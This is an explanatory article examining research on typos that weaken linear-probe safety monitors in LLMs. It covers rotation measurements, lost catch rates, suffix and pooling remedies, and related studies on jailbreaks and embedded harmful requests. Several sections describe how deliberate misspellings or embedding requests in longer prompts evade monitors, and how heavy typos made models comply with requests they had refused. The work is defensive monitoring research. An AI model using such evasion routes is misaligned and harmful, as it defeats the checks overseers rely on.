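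A probe can run before the model produces its next token, which lets it stop the reply but adds delay. It can also run in the background, where it adds no delay but may skip some states if it falls behind. In vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the model usually produces at least one more token after the probe raises an alarm before the reply stops.

It is also easy to read the wrong state by mistake. For Llama models, vLLM delays adding the feed-forward output to the residual stream, so a simple reading after a layer returns only that output. Undercurrent adds the two and passes the sum to the probe. Otherwise, a probe trained on the full residual stream would receive a different kind of vector.

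The position settings count tokens from the start of the text or from the boundary between prompt and reply. An operator can use them to take a reading a fixed number of tokens after the prompt ends, but not ten tokens after a typo, because the probe would first have to find the typo.

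## How much do ordinary typos disturb a monitor?

A monitor that reads one fixed token cannot always avoid typos, because a user may misspell the last word of a message. David and two colleagues measured how much such typos affect the monitor. All three work for Zenity, which provides security for AI agents. The company deploys probes of this kind, according to *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a Zenity Labs post about the study.

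### Rotation at the typo

The researchers first measured the hidden states without any probe. They took 100 ordinary prompts of 100–300 words and replaced single letters with adjacent ones on the keyboard. They compared the hidden states from the clean and corrupted runs at the damaged token, at four depths in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

On average, a typo turned the hidden state by 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, and hardly changed its length. The angle varied widely between typos, with standard deviations of 10 to 24 degrees.

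Some rotation is unavoidable because a typo gives the model a different token, so the two runs start from different vectors at that position. The deeper layers did not consistently reduce the rotation, which is more informative than its presence.

Zenity Labs compares these angles with the 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts and concludes that a typo moves the state more than a change of prompt does. But the 34.6 degrees were measured at the marker ending the user's message, which is the same token in every prompt, while a typo changes the token itself. A fairer baseline would be the rotation from replacing the word with a different, correctly spelled one, which the study does not report.

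The paper's discussion also places the 43 to 56 degree turn at the end of the message, though the researchers measured it at the typo. A single typo ten tokens before the end marker turned the state at the marker by only 4.7 degrees.

The measurements at the typo leave out errors that change the number of tokens. These errors are common, and they could cause a larger or smaller rotation than the errors that were measured.

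### How the disturbance fades

In Llama-3.1-8B, the rotation fell below 15% of its size at the typo within about ten tokens at all four depths, then declined slowly. It declined similarly in the deepest layers of the other two models, though it briefly rose again in two of Qwen's middle layers. The typo's position in the prompt made little difference in any of the models.

Part of the explanation is dilution. Attention weights add up to 1, so as the text grows, each earlier token tends to get a smaller share. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this over longer distances by giving small models pairs of different prompts followed by identical text. The difference between the hidden states faded roughly as

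difference ∝ t^(−α)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt ended. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so 20–28% of the difference remains at ten times the distance. When Xiang increased the attention scores of the prompt tokens to cancel the dilution, the difference stopped fading, at least early in training.

Most of the steep drop in rotation over the first ten tokens probably happens because the damaged position holds a different token and the positions after it do not. Attention heads that focus on nearby tokens may explain why the rotation keeps shrinking over the next few positions. Dilution does not explain the drop. If 150 tokens come before the typo and attention is spread evenly, the typo gets 1/152 of the attention from the next token and 1/161 from the tenth, which is almost the same.

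The fading is also poor evidence that the model repairs typos. Some of Xiang's pairs differed by one correctly spelled word, and the difference between them faded too, although there was no error to correct. Ten tokens after a typo, the two runs may be similar mainly because both are processing the same later words.

### Errors near the end of a message

David and colleagues also measured how far different errors rotated the state at the end marker in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts is a fair comparison here, because both measurements come from the same token.

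| Error | Tokens before the end marker | Rotation at the end marker | Relative to unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 14% |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% |
| Full stop instead of question mark | 1 | 7.9° | 23% |
| Slash instead of question mark | 1 | 26.4° | 76% |

The table varies the kind of error together with the distance, so it does not isolate the effect of either. For the punctuation errors, the rotation at the mark itself was 24.7 degrees for the full stop and 59.9 degrees for the slash. One token later, about a third of the full stop's rotation and somewhat under half of the slash's remained. Even a minor slip can therefore have a noticeable effect if it is the last thing the user types.

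This helps explain the 44.2-degree turn in the "Crance" example, where the misspelled word comes just before the end. The model also began its reply by correcting the spelling, which required some difference near the end of the prompt. The misspelled phishing request is a clearer case of a disturbance with no visible effect on the reply, because the refusal did not change.

The effects of two typos roughly add up. When the typos were about two tokens apart, the disturbance after the first was 1.6 times as large as with one typo. When they were 15 or 25 tokens apart, the disturbance followed the single-typo curve until the second typo, jumped, and settled at 1.8 to 2 times the single-typo level. A message with many typos can therefore leave a larger disturbance at its end than a single typo would.

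### From rotation to score

A typo that moves the hidden state from h to h′ changes z = w · h + b, the value a linear probe converts to its score, by w · (h′ − h). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|z′ − z| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h′ − h‖

If both states have length R and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them follows from the law of cosines:

‖h′ − h‖² = 2R² − 2R² cos θ = 4R² sin²(θ/2)

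Taking the square root and substituting it gives the bound:

|z′ − z| ≤ ‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2)

For R = 1, the distance 2R sin(θ/2) is 0.85 at the typo (θ = 50 degrees) and 0.13 ten tokens later (θ = 7.5 degrees). The largest possible change in z therefore shrinks by a factor of about 6.5 over those ten tokens.

The change reaches this limit only if the state moves exactly along w. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random movement typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w. A random 50-degree turn would change z by about 0.013 ‖w‖, compared with the maximum of 0.85 ‖w‖.

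David and colleagues did not measure how closely the typo shifts align with the probe's weights, or determine whether different typos push the state in a common direction. The angles alone therefore cannot predict how typos affect a monitor, and measuring the effect requires testing an actual probe.

### How many malicious messages the probe missed

For the main test, the researchers used clean messages to train a linear probe that reads the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end marker. They used 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious, from 29 datasets, and repeatedly trained the probe on four fifths of the messages and tested it on the rest.

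They then added up to five errors to each test message. Two were wrong keystrokes, one in the last word and one a few words earlier. The others were a full stop in place of a question mark, an added or missing final full stop, and a capital letter typed too early. They applied only the errors that fitted each message, changing 3.3 characters on average.

| Measure | Clean messages | Messages with errors |
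|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Catch rate at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Catch rate at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The median change in score was about zero for both malicious and benign messages. The loss came from a minority of messages whose scores changed a lot. Among malicious messages, the average score fell by 0.053, but one in twenty scores fell by at least 0.49. Among benign messages, one in twenty scores rose by at least 0.185.

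The position of the errors seems to matter more than their number. A few errors near the end lowered the same probe's catch rate by 12 points, while a typo in every second word lowered it by 6.9. The few errors probably did more harm because they always included some close to the reading point.

Misspelled words may not be the main cause of the 12-point loss, since the test also changed punctuation and capital letters and the researchers did not report the loss from each change separately. Changes to punctuation could affect a probe even when a prompt's meaning stays the same. Fomin found that a classifier could use Llama's hidden states to identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or benign, so a probe can do well partly by recognising their formatting, and a changed full stop could mislead it.

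The test covers only one model and one layer, and its messages come from the same datasets as the training data. The probe performs much worse on unfamiliar datasets, even without typos.

### Why a new threshold or a larger classifier does not help

The researchers measured the 85.4% catch rate after resetting the threshold so that 1% of benign messages with errors raised an alarm. A lower threshold would catch more malicious messages, but it would also flag more benign ones.

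Suppose two benign messages score 0.1 and 0.4, and two malicious ones score 0.8 and 0.9. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 separates the two groups. If a typo lowers the 0.8 to 0.3, that message ranks below a benign one, and no threshold can catch both malicious messages without a false alarm.

Keeping the old threshold may instead move the false alarm rate away from 1%, and David and colleagues do not report what it would have been. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a similar problem in models that make decisions from text. Thresholds chosen on clean text to guarantee 95% reliability met that guarantee on other clean text, but failed to meet it on noisy text in every system tested.

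To test whether the linear probe was too simple, David and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network at the same position. The network lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe. They had trained both only on clean messages, so the network's extra capacity could not help it learn which changes to ignore.

Training a linear probe on messages with errors recovered part of the lost performance, even though the probe still read at the end marker. The end marker therefore still carried useful information that probes trained on clean messages had not learned to use reliably. David and colleagues' conclusion that a probe's reading position matters, rather than how it classifies, is too broad.

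### Truthfulness probes

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that typos also weaken probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes used the hidden state at the statement's last token. For Llama-3.1-8B, their AUC was at least 0.96 on simple clean statements, but it fell as typos and punctuation noise made the text less like what a model normally sees.

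The noise made the true and false statements harder to separate at that position. A mismatch between clean training data and noisy test data does not explain the decline, because each probe was trained and tested on text with the same kind of change.

The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly on a standard test. But when Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether statements were true, its answers also became less reliable as the text became noisier. On the simple statements, the answers worsened faster than the probes did. The study therefore supports the finding that typos disturb final-token probes, but not the idea that only the probes fail. Some of the noise was also unlike anything a user would normally type.

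### How common such errors are

David and colleagues write that over 40% of real inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. This figure comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to examine 500 messages people had sent to a chatbot. The figure also counts messages with unrelated content, so the share with typos alone is the same or lower. In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, 9% of freely written questions contained spelling errors.

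Typing studies help us judge whether 3.3 errors per message is realistic. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do people type on mobile devices?*, asked 37,370 volunteers to copy text on their phones and found 2.3% uncorrected errors. If that means 2.3% of characters, a message of about 145 characters would contain 3.3 errors on average. That makes the number plausible for a message of two or three sentences, but the errors would normally be spread throughout the text instead of concentrated near the end.

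The test also put errors in every message. If errors this harmful affected only 9% of malicious messages, the overall catch rate would fall by about one percentage point. But that small average drop is little reassurance about people who deliberately misspell words to evade a monitor, which they can do without access to the model.

### How well the models coped

Comparing the model with its monitor also requires knowing how much the typos changed the model's replies. David and colleagues gave their three models 50 benign and 50 malicious prompts, each in clean form and at both levels of damage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model had understood the clean and damaged prompts as the same request, and whether its replies were equivalent in content, depth and willingness to help. It judged 594 of the 600 pairs and declined the other six, all from one prompt.

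| Model | Same intent, few errors | Same intent, every second word | Equivalent replies, few errors | Equivalent replies, every second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 91% | 82% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 91% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98% | 90% | 89% | 69% |
| All three | 99% | 91% | 88% | 66% |

The overall rates of 94.6% for intent and 76.6% for equivalent replies combine both levels of damage. Zenity Labs gives 76.6% as the result for a few errors alone, but the correct figure is about 88%.

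Typos therefore do affect the models, especially when every second word has one. With a few errors, though, the models almost always understood the request. The probe, whose task is also to recognise the intent of a request, missed many more malicious messages under the same kind of damage, although the two tests used different sets of messages.

Typos may not have caused all the differences between replies. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gave models the same clean questions twice and found that 7.5% of answers changed, even though the models always chose their most likely next token. Small numerical differences between runs can change an answer. David and colleagues did not compare two replies to the same clean prompt, so the size of this effect in their test is unknown.

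Hu and colleagues also tested how well five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, tolerate typos. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained a typo, then declined, so a typo in every second word is well beyond the level that models handle easily. With a typo in every word, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 30 to 40 points. Typos were especially harmful when concentrated in fewer words, with three in each of 20% of the words doing about twice as much harm as one in each of 50%.

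Typos also changed whether a model refused the request in 27 of the 294 malicious pairs that David and colleagues had judged. In 12, the model became more cautious. In the other 15, it complied with a request it had refused in clean form, mostly when every second word had a typo. Heavy typos can therefore weaken both the monitor and the model's refusals, so we can't rely on the model to refuse requests that the monitor misses.

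## Does reading after the error fix the monitor?

An ordinary single-token monitor reads just after the user's last word, so if that word contains a typo, there is no later user text to read instead. David and colleagues therefore add text after the message and read at the end of that text. On familiar kinds of data, this removes almost all the harm that a few typos do to the monitor. On unfamiliar data, the monitor catches more malicious messages than it does without the added text, but typos still lower its catch rate by about as much.

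### How the suffix works

The method relies on the key-value cache. As a model processes a token, it stores vectors called keys and values at every layer. Later tokens attend to these stored vectors, so the model does not have to process the earlier text again. The monitor uses the cache in five steps:

1. The model processes the user's message as usual and fills the cache.
2. The monitoring software adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the suffix goes in a separate system block after the user's message.
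3. The model processes only the suffix, whose tokens can attend to the whole message through the cache.
4. A linear probe reads the last layer at the suffix's last token.
5. The software deletes the suffix from the cache, and the model writes its answer from the state it had reached after the message.

According to Zenity Labs, the suffix is a request for the model to "take a moment to carefully reflect on the message above" and give a complete, accurate and clear answer. It doesn't mention safety. The researchers use the same wording for every message and train the probe on readings from the end of the suffix.

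Small programming mistakes can spoil such a reading without an obvious sign. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which reuses the cache to audit models that process images, warns against restarting the position numbers at the suffix. It also warns against letting the suffix attend only to itself, which would cut the reading off from the cached input.

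The suffix needs little memory. For each of its 30 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers in each of 8 heads and 32 layers, at two bytes per number:

30 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 ≈ 3.9 million bytes

This amount doesn't depend on the length of the message, but the added time depends on how busy the system is. On an A100, a data-centre processor, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to the processing of a single prompt. With 32 prompts at once, it added 71 milliseconds (35%) for prompts of about 75 tokens and 135 milliseconds (3%) for prompts of about 1,530 tokens. These figures leave out the time the model takes to write its answer, so the relative delay to a full reply would be smaller.

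### Results on familiar data

David and colleagues tested the suffix on the same messages and errors as in their main test. With the suffix, the probe caught 99.26% of clean malicious messages and 98.65% of corrupted ones at a 1% false alarm rate. The ordinary probe at the end marker caught 97.4% and 85.4%. The suffix therefore cut the miss rate on corrupted malicious messages from 14.6% to 1.35%.

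The next table compares the suffix with other remedies by how many percentage points of catch rate each monitor lost to errors. Clustered errors are the few edits near the end of each message, and widespread errors are typos in every second word.

| Monitor | Clustered errors | Widespread typos |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the end marker | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Same probe, trained on corrupted messages | −3.7 | not reported |
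| Linear probe after the suffix | −0.6 | not reported |
| Linear probe on the average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network (MLP) at every token, outputs averaged | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention rule | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

We can't infer from the suffix's result on clustered errors how well it would work on widespread typos. Its last token is always about 30 tokens after the user's last word, but when every second word has a typo, much of the message that token attends to is damaged.

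All three rules that read the whole message did at least as well as the suffix on clustered errors, even though they also read the damaged tokens. The average over the last 16 tokens includes the misspelled last word, yet it lost only 0.9 points. For malicious messages, the 95th-percentile drop in score was 0.49 with the end-marker probe but only 0.022 with this average. A monitor can therefore withstand a few typos without waiting for the model to repair them, as long as it also reads enough undamaged tokens.

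Developers have to train a probe with the scoring rule it will use. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) scored prompts by the highest score that probes trained on the final token gave at any token. In all three models tested, this flagged every prompt in a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. MultiMax avoids this problem better because its training uses the maximum score, so it can learn to keep scores low throughout harmless text.

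### Training on corrupted messages

David and colleagues also kept the probe at the end marker and trained it on messages with random errors. The possible errors were a typo in the last word, an added or missing final full stop, a capital letter typed too early, and a wrong final punctuation mark. Each had a 50% chance of appearing, and every message received at least one. The catch rate on corrupted messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and the rate on clean messages stayed at about 97.5%.

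This training adds no computation when the monitor runs, but developers have to guess which errors users will make. For example, the test included a typo earlier in the message, but the training did not. Errors the probe had trained on also lowered the catch rate. A typo in the last word lowered it to 95.7%, and replacing the final full stop with a slash lowered it to 93.8%, as much as the combination of errors did.

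The suffix leaves a loss of 0.6 points and this training leaves 3.7, about a sixfold difference, though David and colleagues describe it as an order of magnitude. They did not test the two remedies together.

### Why averaging can fail when typos are widespread

If a share p of a message's tokens is damaged, and the damage changes their scores by d on average, the average score for the whole message changes by

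change = p × d

Suppose damage lowers a token's score by 5 (d = −5). If 3 of 150 tokens are damaged, the average score falls by only 0.1, but if half are damaged, it falls by 2.5. The attention rule can give damaged tokens less weight, and MultiMax will often still select a high-scoring token.

This is essentially David and colleagues' explanation for the MLP's loss of 16.8 points, but it is incomplete. The average over the last 16 tokens can't give damaged tokens less weight either, and it lost only 4.5 points. Unlike that average, the MLP average covers the whole message and passes each token through a neural network trained only on clean text, which may respond erratically to damaged tokens. The attention rule and MultiMax use similar networks but lost less, so the problem may come from combining such a network with equal weights. Testing a linear probe averaged over the whole message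 would help settle this.

The attention rule and MultiMax may not be much better than the 16-token average under widespread typos. They lost only about half a point less, and the standard deviations of their losses across rounds of testing were 1.8 and 1.4 points.

### Results on unfamiliar data

In all the tests so far, the probe trained on other messages from the same datasets it was tested on. David and colleagues also left each of their 29 datasets out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. Measuring the catch rate at 1% false alarms requires both malicious and benign messages, and only seven datasets contain both. The table shows the average catch rates on those seven.

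| Monitor | Clean | Clustered errors | Widespread typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the end marker | 38.9% | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| Linear probe after the suffix | 47.2% | 42.7% | not reported |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 44.3% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| MLP average | 40.6% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Attention rule | 46.3% | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| MultiMax | 44.3% | 43.4% | 38.1% |

The suffix raised the catch rate on clean messages from 38.9% to 47.2%. But clustered errors then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the suffix. In both cases, the monitor lost 9–10% of the malicious messages it had caught in clean form, so the near-complete fix appears only on familiar data. Zenity Labs acknowledges that the remedies help less on unfamiliar datasets, but by this measure the suffix doesn't protect against typos there at all.

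The suffix still caught more corrupted malicious messages than the ordinary probe, because it had a higher detection rate on clean ones. The attention rule caught even more, at 47.7%.

The ordinary probe's small loss is partly misleading because it caught only 0.5% of clean attacks in one dataset and 2.4% in another, so errors could not lower those rates much. On the two datasets where it worked best, it lost 8.1 and 11.2 points to clustered errors, much as it did on familiar data. The suffix may still help on datasets like these, but David and colleagues do not report its results for each one.

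The suffix's own loss rose from 0.6 points on familiar data to 4.5 on unfamiliar data, and low catch rates do not explain the rise. One possible reason is that unfamiliar messages more often score close to the threshold, where a small change can push them across.

The one-point difference between the two losses is too small to show that the suffix makes a monitor more sensitive to typos. The averages cover only seven datasets, and one of them has only about 50 benign messages out of 5,000. A 1% limit on false alarms allows none in that dataset, so one benign message with a high score can determine the threshold.

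The ranking of the other monitors changed as well. MultiMax was among the most robust to widespread typos on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it lost 6.2 points, the most of any monitor tested. The MLP average lost 5.1 points, slightly less than the ordinary linear probe. A developer who relied only on the familiar-data results could easily choose a poor rule.

A deployed monitor might do worse than these figures suggest, because the researchers reset the threshold for every dataset and kind of error. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. When David and colleagues instead fixed the threshold at 0.5, every probe they tested without the suffix flagged at least 97% of one set of benign conversations about using software tools. At that threshold, the suffix raised overall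 accuracy on clean messages from 77.5% to 81.5%, close to MultiMax's 82.1%.

Even the improvement on clean messages may depend on the test. David and Fomin later tested a similar suffix on nine unfamiliar datasets without typos. This suffix also asked the model only to read carefully and answer completely. They compared it with a suffix that asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The table shows how many percentage points each suffix changed the catch rate at 1% false alarms, compared with no suffix.

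| Model | Read carefully | Classify as malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9.1 | +19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +17.3 | +24.2 |

The Llama results do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different datasets and somewhat different wording. The results show that adding neutral text can make a monitor worse. The classifying suffix looks more promising, though nobody has reported how it handles typos.

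### What could explain the gain?

The suffix changes several things at once, and the experiments separate few of them. David and colleagues mainly credit distance from the error. The suffix moves the reading about 30 tokens further away, and most of the rotation fades within about ten. They did not isolate the effect of distance, which would have required varying the suffix length and measuring the catch rate at each length.

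Each added token also lets the model process the message further. Every suffix token can draw on clues that came after a damaged word, which could help the model work out what the word meant. Because each added token increases both distance and processing, the experiment can't separate their effects.

A third possibility is the fixed wording just before the reading point. The end marker is the same token in every message, but the words before it vary. At the end of a fixed suffix, attention heads that focus on nearby tokens would attend to the same text each time, which could make the reading steadier. David and Fomin's suffix about the ocean, a fixed sentence unrelated to the task, barely changed Llama's AUC on clean, unfamiliar data, so fixed wording does not seem to improve a monitor by itself. This result does not show whether fixed wording protects against typos.

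The wording of the question may matter less in larger models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that detect sabotage and deception after a follow-up question. On one test, the choice of question changed the AUC by up to 0.33 in a 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 in models of the same family with 9 billion or more parameters.

David and colleagues isolated only one of these causes, the *role boundary*, and they measured its effect on angles rather than catch rates. They placed the same suffix either inside the user's message or in a separate system block. Using the separate block roughly halved the rotation that errors caused at the suffix's last token, a difference of about 9 degrees in the last layer.

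If 9 degrees is about half the shift, roughly 9 degrees remained even in the separate block. That is more than the 4.7 degrees caused at the ordinary end marker by a typo ten tokens earlier, though the typos in this test may have been closer to the end of the message. Still, the reading after the suffix doesn't seem especially close to its clean version, so the probe may work well because the remaining shift has little effect on its score.

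The gain could come from retraining the probe. Each probe learned its own weights, and those learned after the suffix may depend on directions that typos hardly change. Measuring how far typos shift the activations along each probe's weights would test this. Extra training data does not explain the gain, because the two probes had the same design, training messages and settings.

All these readings came from layer 31, so the study doesn't compare a layer where repair is complete with one where it isn't. It also doesn't measure whether the model has recovered the intended words by the end of the suffix. The results fit the proposal that monitors should read where repair is complete, but they fit equally well if the model repairs nothing and the monitor benefits from a steadier context.

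### Independent evidence for later readings

No independent group appears to have repeated the typo test, but two other teams found that a probe can work better when something follows the text it evaluates.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI gave GPT-4o a passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and applied a probe at the last token. This worked better than a last-token probe without the question, especially with few training examples. Asking only after the passage worked almost as well as asking both before and after. A question after the passage can't change the passage's hidden states, so most of the gain must come from later processing.

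*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) adds learned vectors instead of words. A small extra layer processes these vectors, and the software then discards them. Some models already use this layer to guess upcoming tokens and so write faster. On Qwen3.5-9B, one learned vector was 90.1% accurate at detecting user instructions that contradicted the system's instructions, compared with 80.2% for a small network at the last token and 92.9% for MultiMax. Neither team tested misspelled text.

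The model's reply is another place to read after an error. In Llama-3.1, the eighth token of the reply is about twelve tokens past the end marker, and the reply usually has no typos. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from the prompt with readings from the first reply token and from the average of the first eight. For predicting whether the reply would be unsafe, switching from the best prompt reading to the best reply reading changed the AUC by only −0.003 to +0.009. Some test prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, which may have hidden a difference between positions.

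In other results, the best place to read depends on what the monitor is looking for. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that signs of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) are stronger and steadier during the reply than in the prompt. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found the opposite for made-up answers in larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUC was 0.630 just before the reply began and 0.601 four tokens later.

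A monitor can read both the prompt and the reply. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reads every token and updates its score as an AI agent works. It could therefore catch a misspelled request that it missed at first, if the agent's later behaviour reveals the intent. By then, however, the agent may already have started to act.

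## What can a reading after repair miss?

If a model fully restored a misspelled prompt at some point, its hidden states from there on would be the same as for the correct spelling. A monitor reading those states could not detect the error, because identical vectors get identical scores. The error sometimes matters for monitoring because it can be a sign that the model is about to misread the request or that someone is misspelling words on purpose. Reading after the repair instead of before it can also lose information unrelated to typos, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it.

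### Signs of damage

In practice, models don't erase the signs of damage. Garg and Beck used a probe to tell damaged prompts from intact ones. It read only the last prompt token, which they never damaged. On science questions, damage was slightly easier to detect at the deepest layer tested, where the probe's AUC was 0.986 to 0.995 across the five pretrained models, up from 0.95 to 0.97 after the first layer.

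These prompts were fairly easy cases, with at least 10% of the unprotected text damaged. Deleting words and inserting sentences also change a prompt's length, which a probe could use without detecting anything odd about the words. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from the last prompt token whether a model's code will pass its tests, then repeats the analysis after removing the part of each hidden-state dimension that a linear fit to prompt length explains. The same correction would make the damage detector's results easier to interpret.

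Damage that looks plausible takes more layers to detect. In the 10-layer arithmetic model, a probe detected zeros after the first layer with an AUC of 0.98. When the wrong numbers lay within the sequence's normal range, the AUC was only 0.60 after the first layer and rose to 0.84 by the seventh. A zero is unusual in any of these sequences, but detecting that 152 is wrong between 676 and 749 requires working out the pattern. Typos that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", may likewise need a reading from a later layer than non-words such as "Crance".

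### Whether the model is about to fail

Models often answer damaged prompts correctly. To find the ones they get wrong, Garg and Beck used their failure probe, which reads the last prompt token after the first layer and has an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Flagging the 10% of prompts that the probe rated most likely to fail caught 16–33% of all failures, and 58–77% of the flagged prompts did fail.

The probe found a low share of failures partly because it could flag only 10% of prompts. If 30% of prompts fail, even a perfect predictor that flags 10% can find only a third of the failures. The high share of correct flags also depends on how common failures are. On average, the probe found 2.6 times as many failures as random flagging would. If only 5% of prompts failed and that advantage stayed the same, about 13% of the flagged prompts would be failures.

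This reading is taken from the first layer at the last prompt token. Attention there can collect information from every token in the prompt, but the vectors it collects still represent each token separately because no earlier layer has combined them. The first layer can therefore register that a prompt contains strange fragments, but it can't use an interpretation that forms only in deeper layers.

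The probe estimates the risk of failure before most of the repair could have happened. It may partly measure how hard the question is as well as how damaged the prompt is, since its training labels count any wrong answer to a damaged prompt as a failure. Because reading from slightly deeper layers helps little, a system could use the first-layer reading to ask the user to rephrase before running the remaining layers.

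### Harmful requests inside longer prompts

Doda's study shows how a reading at the end of a prompt can miss something that was detectable earlier, though it doesn't involve typos. Doda trained probes on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, using readings from the last prompt token, and tested them on new harmful requests, first in plain form and then embedded in longer prompts.

| Model | Plain requests caught | Embedded requests caught |
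|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% |

Larger probes did not solve the problem. Doda's probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised the catch rate on embedded requests to 78.0% in Llama, made little difference in Mistral, and lowered the rate to 55.7% in OLMo3.

Doda next applied the same probes at earlier positions. In 87 of Llama's 250 misses, Doda could locate the original request within the longer prompt, and in all 87 the probe detected it at the request's own tokens. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the end of the prompt. The result was the same for the other two models, where Doda could locate the request in 65 of 118 misses and 127 of 328 misses.

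This suggests that the probe could detect the request where it appeared but no longer at the end. But the comparison favours the earlier position, because it takes the highest of several scores there and only one score at the end. In Llama, the highest score at any position also averaged 0.998 for harmless questions. A fairer test would compare the harmful requests with harmless passages of the same length.

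### Why the highest score is not enough

If a request's own tokens reveal it, a monitor could score every token and use the highest score. With Doda's probes, this caught every embedded request but also flagged all the harmless questions. At the last token, the same probes flagged only 23–36% of those questions, so the questions' alarming wording can't fully explain why scoring every token flagged them all.

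For the probes to raise false alarms on every question, either high scores must be very common at positions they were not trained on, or a template token that appears in every prompt must always score highly. Occasional high scores at untrained positions would not be enough, because a ten-token question has a 99% chance of at least one high score only if each token has a 37% chance, assuming the tokens are independent.

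Taking the highest score across tokens can work if the probe is trained that way. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) compared a last-token probe with one that reads all layers, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. Both had to tell true statements from false ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 training examples, and the all-token probe was better with more. The all-token probe may need more data because it has far more weights to learn (about 100,000 in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,584).

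Even with this design, requests embedded in longer text are harder to classify. Wu and Wei wrote pairs of nearly identical requests, one harmful and one harmless. They also placed both requests in each pair inside the same longer text, either a jailbreak or a document for an AI agent to read, such as an email. With up to a million training examples, the all-token probe reached an AUC of 0.90 on the plain pairs in all seven Qwen2.5 models. It reached 0.90 in all but the smallest model when the requests were inside documents, but only in the three largest models, those with at least 14 billion parameters, when the requests were inside jailbreaks.

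### Following the whole prompt

Doda also tried a model of how the hidden states change from token to token. It reduces each hidden state in the user's text to 64 numbers and compares the resulting sequence, z, with two statistical models, one fitted to plain harmful requests and one to harmless prompts. These are hidden Markov models, which treat a text as moving between a few phases, here two, each with its own typical vectors. For a text of T tokens, the score is

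score = (1/T) [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

A positive score means that the sequence is more typical of harmful requests. Doda chose the alarm threshold using only the plain training prompts.

| Model | Embedded requests caught | Last-token misses recovered | Harmless questions flagged | Same questions flagged by the last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% | 23.0% |
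| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% | 36.0% |

This is better on both counts, but the test may overstate how well the method works. The harmless questions were not embedded in longer text, so the trajectory model could have learned to react to the surrounding text instead of the request. This is a real concern because the method caught nearly all the embedded requests, even though a 10-token request in a 200-token prompt supplies only a twentieth of the terms in the formula's average.

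Within each set of prompts, the score correlated only weakly to moderately with length (at most 0.48). That doesn't rule out a difference between the sets. Testing the method on pairs like Wu and Wei's, which share the same surrounding text, would show whether it detects the request itself. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not as a monitor ready for use.

### Harmfulness and refusal

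Even positions a few tokens apart can carry different safety information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that close the user's message. Both positions have access to the full instruction. In a post about the study, they explain that removing those template tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

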